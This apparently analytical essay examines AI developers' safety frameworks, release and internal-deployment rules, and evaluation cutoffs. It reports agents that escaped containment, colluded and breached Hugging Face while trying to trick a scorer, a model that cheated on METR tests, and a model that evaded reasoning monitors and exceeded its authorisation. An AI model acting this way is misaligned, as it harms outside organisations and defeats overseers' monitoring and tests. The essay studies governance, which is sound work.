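The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute about what OpenAI's framework required. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without meeting its own commitments and might therefore have broken California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that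 the company rejected the allegation. OpenAI argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also act autonomously for long periods.

The text gives some support to both sides. The column describing the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the column listing the required safeguards doesn't. If a law were ambiguous, a regulator could issue guidance or a court could rule on its meaning. Here OpenAI interpreted its own rule, and the allegation came only after the release.

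To meet its legal duties, OpenAI later published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which is now its official framework under SB 53. The highest cybersecurity tier in this framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word, but OpenAI can approve continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Preparedness Framework instead calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its official framework, so the promise to halt probably has less legal force than it would if OpenAI had included it in the newer framework.

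### Astra reaches Critical

The wording of the halt became important in August 2026, when OpenAI tested Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
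| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with restricted access to its advanced cyber capabilities |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company made the designation. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, took full control of a well-protected operating system.

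The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that didn't yet meet its stricter controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published 11 days later, reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

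OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it hadn't yet determined that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. It had also promised to halt only until it had specified safeguards, which it could claim to have done by setting the new controls.

Neither defence is fully convincing. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out, so the halt should have applied from 7 August. On 18 August OpenAI said only that it had "defined and started implementing" security requirements over the preceding weeks. It had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still only planning the update. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, but the framework's wording required more than a slowdown.

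*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company had 16 months to decide on a standard in advance, but it set its requirements while the model was already in development.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework since. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to make this official. The latest account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and mentions that OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

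### Rewritten promises or real safeguards

One reading of these events is that companies rewrite strict promises when the promises become hard to keep. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it, and later dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI replaced a full halt with a partial one and, while the halt rule should have applied, announced that it would revise the framework. In each case, the company alone decided whether the change was justified.

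The other reading is that the thresholds worked, though less strictly than promised. Opus 4 had safeguards that earlier Claude models lacked. OpenAI took 27 days to release Astra after its first warning about the model. It also paused many tasks and accepted what it called "great cost and delays". It first let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to widen access for defenders later. Ordinary users received a version with stronger restrictions, which OpenAI warned could sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

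Some of this would have happened without a threshold. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause mainly to a July incident in which its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company might also delay a dangerous model because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity.

The threshold most clearly affected monitoring. OpenAI already required automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its previous one used tools in training or evaluation. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity monitored.

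Even with better safeguards, a new model can pose more risk than its predecessor if it is much more dangerous. In OpenAI's own tests with users trying to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. If the number of attempts stayed the same but each success did more than about five times as much harm, total harm from these requests would still rise. Other safeguards, such as banning users and monitoring accounts, would lower that total, and the test results may not match real use.

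One of OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring the reasoning a model writes while it works, also became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in this reasoning and can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct it to. This doesn't show that Astra was more dangerous overall, because it was less likely to break safety restrictions in other tests. But it does make the added monitoring less useful than the resources spent on it suggest.

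Both companies kept the parts of their promises that they could fulfil within weeks, such as classifiers, monitoring and restricted access, but weakened the parts that could have stopped development for an unknown period. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a company rewrites its promise if a long halt would hurt it more, but two companies are too few to establish a general rule.

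### Whether halting alone increases risk

Anthropic's argument about competition, if correct, would justify weakening a promise to pause. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, which could increase overall risk. This is a form of leakage, so the break-even formula from the banking example applies.

In that formula, s = d / (k − h + d), h is now the chance of severe harm if the careful company leads and doesn't pause, d is how much a pause reduces h, and k is the chance of severe harm if the rival leads. Pausing increases total risk if it gives the rival a chance greater than s of taking the lead.

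Suppose the careful company's risk, h, is 2 percent, and a pause reduces it to 1.5 percent. If the rival's risk is 4 percent, pausing increases the total risk when it gives the rival more than a 20 percent chance of taking the lead. If the rival is no riskier than the careful company was before the pause, pausing can't increase the total.

That chance depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the rival is. Suppose the careful company doesn't know its exact lead, but any value from zero to twice the average is equally likely. The table shows the ratio of the rival's risk to the careful company's above which a pause increases total risk.

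| Average lead | Two-week pause | Two-month pause | Four-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 7.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

On these grounds, a long pause is much easier to oppose than a short one, which is hard to oppose unless the race is very close or the rival is very careless. In the table, every pause reduces risk by the same amount, but a longer one may reduce it more. If a two-month pause cut the careful company's risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, a rival three months behind would have to be twice as risky, instead of 1.5 times, before the pause backfired.

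Leads in AI are short. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the most capable models. The gap may have changed since, and it may be different for cyberattack ability than for general ability. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so one could easily be four times as risky as a model that OpenAI controls. OpenAI's closest rivals may be only weeks behind, but some of them, including Anthropic, have their own safety policies and safeguards. For these companies, k is probably much closer to h.

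The formula also assumes that only the leader's model matters. Whether or not OpenAI pauses, a developer of open-weight models will probably reach the same capability at about the same time, and its model will cause harm. A pause adds to that harm only if being first makes a difference. It might, because customers and investors could move to the rival, or because defenders would have less time to fix software flaws before attackers got a similar model. OpenAI's staged release reduces the second problem by giving defenders access to the advanced capabilities while the general public has none.

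A pause can also change how the rival behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which competitors can trade safety for speed. In such a race, a rival that had little hope of winning might take less care once a pause gave it a chance at the lead, while one that was rushing only because it feared falling further behind might slow down and take more care. The formula treats k as fixed, so it would understate the danger of pausing in the first case and overstate it in the second.

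Anthropic has responded by recommending standards for the whole industry and promising less on its own. But if every developer waits for the others to pause, none will, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Laufer and colleagues found the same problem between a developer and its customer, where a rule that bound both firms let each rely on the other. A law requiring all leading developers to pause at the same threshold would largely remove the argument that pausing hands the lead to a rival, but only among developers the law could reach.

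## Release rules and the risks that arise before release

Even a law that made every leading developer pause at the same threshold would have to define which activities must stop. Many safety rules for AI apply to release, when people outside the company can first use a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "deployment decisions" to mean decisions to release a model, an application or a service. By the time of release, the developer has already trained and tested the model, and its staff have often used it in their work.

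Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Developers increasingly rely on this internal deployment for engineering and AI research, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes.

A capable model can cause harm if outsiders misuse it, if thieves copy it, or if it takes damaging actions that nobody asked for. A release rule mainly reduces misuse by outsiders. Thieves can copy a model before its release, and OpenAI accepts in its account of Astra that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

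Suppose a stricter release rule keeps a model off the market for three more months. Outsiders can't misuse it during that time unless someone steals it. But the developer can still use it to write software and help with research, and chips that would have served customers are free for internal work. If staff use the model more, or for longer, before strong safeguards are in place, the risks of theft and unauthorised action can rise. This is leakage, as when bank lending moves outside the rules, but here the risk moves to an earlier stage within the same company. The delay also costs the developer revenue, which could leave it with less money to build and run models, so internal use may not increase overall. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

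### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other, reach the internet and enter other companies' systems. They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

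| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start to communicate and reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, fixes some of the problems and later resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents re-establish contact with each other |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
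| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face made the attack public three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could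 trick it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company didn't cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or the extent of the breach.

The evidence about safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company hadn't used its protections for released models in these tests. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack computer systems in the same kind of test by more than a factor of 100. If a hundredfold reduction were typical, 10,000 unprotected test runs would pose as much of this risk as a million protected ones, so a model can be dangerous even when few people use it.

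OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this result probably overstates how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar problem.

Developers need to know what a model can do if a user gets round its protections, so they have reason to test it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a release needs. A stricter release rule that requires more of these tests could increase the time capable models spend running with weak protection, unless it also sets standards for the tests.

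### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, but didn't reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users clearly what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets an extremely high standard for models it delivers to users, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

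Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hoped to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base model through further reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. Further training may be the best way to correct the faults, but it takes place before any release rule applies. It is unclear from the public reports whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

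About a week earlier, a different OpenAI agent had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in response. It had already spent part of August isolating its research systems from the internet, so containing these models was evidently harder than it had expected.

These incidents show that AI models can break into other companies' systems before release, but not that stricter release rules were the cause. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July attack, so no release rule was keeping it inside the company, and Anthropic's breaches involved mistakes in setting up tests. GPT-6.1 Astra fits better because a release standard did keep it off the market. But OpenAI might well have reused the base model anyway, and there are no reports that the cancelled release led to any harm. To test the mechanism,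 researchers would need to know whether models spend longer in internal use after a company tightens its release rules, and whether serious incidents become more common.

### When a delay reduces risk

Whether delaying a release reduces total risk depends partly on how dangerous the model is inside the company. Suppose a developer has just finished a model, and equally capable models will be freely available in 50 weeks. Until then, misuse by people outside the company causes 2 units of expected harm for each week the model is on the market. After that, withholding the model prevents no misuse.

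Before release, the model's own actions and the risk of theft cause x more units of harm a week than they would after release. Only this extra harm counts, because staff may go on using the model after release as well. If the developer waits D weeks, the total is

x × D + 2 × (50 − D)

Each week of delay adds x units of risk and removes 2, so waiting lowers the total risk if x is less than 2 and raises it if x is greater.

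A developer can also use the delay to improve its safeguards. Suppose eight weeks of work halve the harm from outside misuse, to 1 unit a week, with no further improvement. In the last column of the table, the same work also cuts the extra internal harm from 3 units a week to 0.5, starting in week 9.

| Delay | x = 1, no improvement | x = 3, no improvement | x = 3, less misuse after release | x = 3, less misuse and better internal safeguards |
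|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 weeks | 92 | 108 | 66 | 66 |
| 20 weeks | 80 | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| 30 weeks | 70 | 130 | 110 | 55 |

If the developer improves only its safeguards against misuse, an eight-week delay reduces total harm by about a third. Each further week adds 3 units of harm and removes only 1, so the benefit is gone by week 25. A rule that required a 30-week delay would therefore cause more harm than no delay. If the developer also makes internal use safer, a longer delay continues to reduce total harm.

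An eight-week delay that halves misuse is worthwhile in this example unless x is above 7.25, which is more than three and a half times the weekly harm from releasing the model immediately. The case for a short delay is therefore strong if the developer uses the time well. But nobody has good estimates of x for real models, and a developer that expects to profit from a release has a reason to exaggerate x.

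The extra internal harm may also grow during the delay, because staff could use the model to help build a more capable successor, which would pose its own risks inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because a company's internal choices determine what it can release later and when. It also notes that companies often fix problems once the public can see them. A model that stays inside the company doesn't get that scrutiny.

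A developer can avoid much of the extra harm by limiting internal use as well as release. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra and paused many of the training runs and tests in which its most capable models could run code or use tools. But some safety work requires a running model, so stopping everything would delay better safeguards. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

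### Laws on internal use

Some rules already apply before release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice (a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act) all address developers' internal use of their models. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, all three call on developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk.

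Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could fall well short of those thresholds.

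*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that existing rules don't specify what information developers must provide about these models. A company could therefore submit a report on time without giving regulators enough detail to judge the risk.

It is less clear whether the AI Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open, while Ansari cites work by Matteo Pistillo for the view that the Act applies with only narrow exceptions. One of the Act's recitals excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next product could count as essential, but that is harder to argue for an experimental model like the one behind the July attack.

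Laws that exempt research but regulate deployment create a similar problem, because a model doing everyday work inside an AI company could count as either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that such models could escape the rules entirely.

Regulators may not need new laws to close this gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. But developers have little certainty about a broad interpretation until a regulator adopts it or a court confirms it.

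OpenAI's framework for complying with SB 53 and the AI Act covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The July attack appears to fit that description, but the wording gives OpenAI wide discretion over which other cases count.

### Safety cases before training continues

A developer can't escape a rule by keeping a model in-house if the rule already applies during training. OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases would work this way. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), but OpenAI would require one earlier, while a model is still in training.

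Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's process would work. Someone from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected training.

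That last requirement might have prevented the July attack, because an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in May. But the initial safety case might not have helped, because OpenAI had tested the system meant to contain the agents, and the agents escaped through then-unknown software flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A safety case therefore needs to include a plan for stopping training if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

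OpenAI has since tightened its controls before release. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes encryption for saved copies of the model and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. In November, OpenAI said it believed frontier training should happen without live internet access, and that it now monitored all internal deployments that use tools. It also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated systems. These changes address weaknesses that the July attack exposed, but OpenAI still decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

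### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could provide a check on those decisions. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

How useful these evaluators are will depend on what they can see. The investigators of the July attack had about 1,300 agent transcripts, but almost all their data came from a single week. Similar behaviour had begun in May. For a thorough investigation, METR recommends in The Decoder that investigators be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents.

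Evaluators also need someone who will act on what they find. An embedded evaluator who had seen the warning signs in May could have told OpenAI's leadership, but couldn't have stopped the training run without authority from the company or a regulator. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to publish criticism.

Shared rules would make it easier for one developer to stop a run. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI has also proposed that developers be required to show that their safeguards work before they build models beyond agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December. The first check would examine how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the limits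 or what a developer would have to do to pass.

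## Evaluation cutoffs: when a test score decides whether a model is released

Any check before a release or a training run requires someone to decide what a test result means. An evaluation cutoff settles this in advance, but the developer usually makes several choices that affect the result.

In a typical capability evaluation, testers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, along with instructions and tools. They run each task one or more times, mark the answers and combine the marks into a score. Developers want a low score on a test of dangerous ability, because it lets them avoid extra duties, and a high score on a safety test, such as one that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

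| Choice | Lowers a dangerous-ability score | Raises a safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Leave out those the model does well | Leave out requests it handles badly |
| Effort | Give the model few tools and little time | Make little effort to get round its safeguards |
| Scoring | Count doubtful successes as failures | Count partly harmful answers as refusals |
| Attempts | Run each task once | Retest until the model passes |
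| Publication | Report the lowest result | Report the highest result |

Many of these choices can have an innocent reason, such as running each task only once because it is cheaper. Effort is especially hard for outsiders to check, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability or may only have lacked the right tools. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

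### Retesting until the model passes

Suppose a developer must pass a safety test before release, and an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If p is the chance of passing on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of passing at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An unsafe model with a 10 percent chance of passing on each try has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries. Suppose the regulator makes the test stricter and halves the chance per try to 5 percent. A developer that still makes five tries then has a 23 percent chance of passing, but one that makes ten has a 40 percent chance. The second developer does twice as much testing, and the risk barely changes. To limit the chance of passing in ten tries to 10 percent, the regulator would have to cut the chance per try to about 1 percent.

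If nobody limits the number of tries, the developer keeps trying as long as the expected gain from one more try exceeds its cost. If a try costs $1 million and a release is worth $50 million, another try is worthwhile whenever the chance of passing is above 2 percent, however many have already failed. A stricter cutoff that lowers the chance from 10 to 5 percent therefore only delays the release. The developer won't try at all if the chance falls below 2 percent.

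Repeated attempts at a test are rarely independent, since a model that fails badly once will probably fail badly again. Luck matters most for models close to the cutoff. A developer that fixes a fault before retesting is doing what the rule intends, so the number of attempts alone doesn't prove that it is gaming the test.

The clearest evidence of selective testing in AI comes from a quality ranking, not a safety test. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers had an unstated policy of letting some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

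To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference. Even so, a developer free to hide the lower score would have gained several places. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their true level on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap could be real, because voters may prefer one version's answers.

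Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the Arena can raise a model's scores with limited benefits on other tasks. When they increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, a model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they estimated the benefit of private testing with simulations and their own entries. The paper's simulation results conflict, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. The evidence that developers tested many versions is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much they gained.

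### Reporting a score just below the trigger

With a capability threshold, a developer may want to make its model look weaker. Suppose a model has a true score of 60 and would do 60 units of harm if nobody took precautions. The trigger for mandatory safeguards is 70, so the developer has no reason to hide the score. People outside the company see the score and take precautions. For example, software makers fix flaws sooner, and customers limit what the model can access. These precautions cut the harm by a third, to 40.

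The regulator then lowers the trigger to 50. If the developer reported honestly, it would now have to add safeguards that cut the harm by 80 percent. Instead, it tries less hard to draw out the model's ability and reports a score of 49. Outsiders believe the report and drop their precautions.

| Trigger | Reported score | Precautions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | Taken by outsiders | 40 |
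| 50 | 60 | Mandatory safeguards | 12 |
| 50 | 49 | None | 60 |

The stricter trigger backfires in the last row because it gives the developer a reason to distort information that others were using. Whether it increases harm on average depends on how many developers in this position do this. If a share q of them report 49 and the rest report honestly, average harm is 60q + 12(1 − q). This exceeds the original 40 only when q is above about 58 percent, so the lower trigger can still reduce harm even if half of these developers understate their scores.

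The backfire also requires outsiders to trust the report. If they find a score of 49 suspicious and keep their precautions, harm stays at 40.

### One model, three scores

Even an evaluator who doesn't want to distort a result may face a scoring choice that changes it greatly. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

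| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol would score below a 50-hour cutoff under METR's standard method and above it under either of the others.

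Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The better choice also depends on what the threshold is for. A model that breaks into its test environment has shown some skill at attacking computer systems, but it hasn't shown that it can complete a long software project.

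METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below even the High threshold in that area, but treats it as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

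METR did the scoring and published all three results, so there is no sign of manipulation in this case. METR also reported that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A developer running its own tests could therefore change the score by rewording the instructions, perhaps without intending to.

To prove manipulation, an investigator would have to show that a firm deliberately produced or chose a misleading result. Volkswagen's test-detecting software meets that standard. The Chatbot Arena case is less clear, because developers picked their best scores but the organisers allowed it. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer deliberately lowering a dangerous-ability score to stay under a cutoff, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes applied safeguards before tests showed that a model needed them. The absence of proven cases is only mildly reassuring,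 because a developer can get a low score by putting little effort into testing, without making any false statement.

### Raising the bar on a test that firms can falsify

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test for a regulator when firms can secretly alter what the test measures. Their main example is car emissions. The regulator wants to approve only products that meet a true standard, while the firm wants approval regardless of quality. The firm can make its product look better, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. They show that the regulator should set the working standard above the true one.

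For example, suppose a product should be approved if its true score is at least 50 out of 100. Approval is worth $100 million to a firm, and each point of exaggeration costs $5 million, so no firm will exaggerate by more than 20 points. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 50, products with true scores as low as 30 get through. If it sets the mark at 70, reaching it is just worth the money for a firm whose product has a true score of 50, but not for one whose product is at 49. The regulator then approves exactly the products that should be approved, even though many of the passing scores are false. But firms with good products also have to spend money on exaggeration, and one whose product has a true score of 55 spends $75 million to reach 70.

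Raising the mark further does damage. At 80, good products with true scores between 50 and 60 can no longer afford to pass.

If exaggeration costs only $1.5 million per point, firms can afford to add up to 66 points, so even a pass mark of 100 lets through products with true scores as low as about 34. The best test in the model then gives some bad products a small chance of approval. For a product with a true score of 40, faking a score of 100 would cost $90 million and leave the firm with a gain of $10 million. If an honest score of 40 instead has a 10 percent chance of approval, the firm can expect the same $10 million without faking anything. The regulator then approves a tenth of such products rather than all of them.

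When falsification costs even less, the best test may also have to reject some good products. When it costs nothing, the test gives the regulator no useful information, whatever the pass mark, and the regulator can learn something only by detecting the falsification itself. Raising the pass mark is therefore useful only if falsification is expensive enough, which is consistent with the real-share formula for diesel cars.

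For a capability trigger, the safety margin has to go in the other direction, because the developer wants its model to look less capable. Suppose the developer in the earlier example can lower its reported score by less than 20 points. A trigger of 50 misses the model with a true score of 60, but a trigger of 40 catches it. The effect of tightening is therefore non-monotone: lowering the trigger from 70 to 50 raises harm from this model from 40 to 60, but lowering it further to 40 reduces harm to 12. Even at 40, developers of models with true scores between 40 and 60 may still avoid the safeguards.

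### When applicants know more than the regulator

A higher bar looks better when the firm can't alter the result and can only decide whether to take the test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a drug company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. A trial costs $10 million. An effective drug has an 80 percent chance of approval, and an ineffective one can still be approved by luck.

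| Profit if approved | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Expected gain from testing one |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $40 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million |

In the second row, companies find it profitable to test drugs they know to be useless. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs will be ineffective. A tenfold cut in a useless drug's chance of passing, to 0.5 percent, makes those trials unprofitable. Companies then stop submitting useless drugs, which eliminates all the false approvals rather than just nine tenths of them.

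Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, derived a general rule for companies that are unsure whether their drugs work. If companies run only trials they expect to be profitable, the share of approvals that are wrong is at most

cutoff × profit from approval / cost of the trial

where the cutoff is the highest chance of passing that the test allows an ineffective product. The cutoff should therefore be well below the cost of the trial divided by the profit. Setting it at a quarter of that ratio keeps wrong approvals to 25 percent or less.

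Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, identify a critical cutoff below which further tightening prevents no more false approvals and only keeps out good products. In the billion-dollar example, this cutoff is 1 percent. Below that, companies submit no ineffective drugs, so moving from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would only make it harder for effective drugs to pass. Using rough public data, they estimate a critical cutoff of 10 to 20 percent for a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, compared with the usual 5 percent. Their result assumes that companies know exactly how well their drugs work, which makes such a loose cutoff look safer than it is.

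AI developers have less reason to hold back an unsafe model from testing, because testing is cheap compared with the value of a release. The money already spent on training doesn't affect this choice, since the developer can't recover it by skipping the test. If an evaluation costs $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion, the developer loses money on average by testing an unsafe model only if the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and few safety tests could be that reliable.

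A regulator could instead make failure more expensive. If it published every failed test, for example, the publicity might cost the developer $60 million in lost business. With a 5 percent chance of passing, the developer would expect to gain $50 million from a release, lose $57 million from failure, and pay $1 million for the test. It would therefore have no reason to submit a model it knew to be unsafe.

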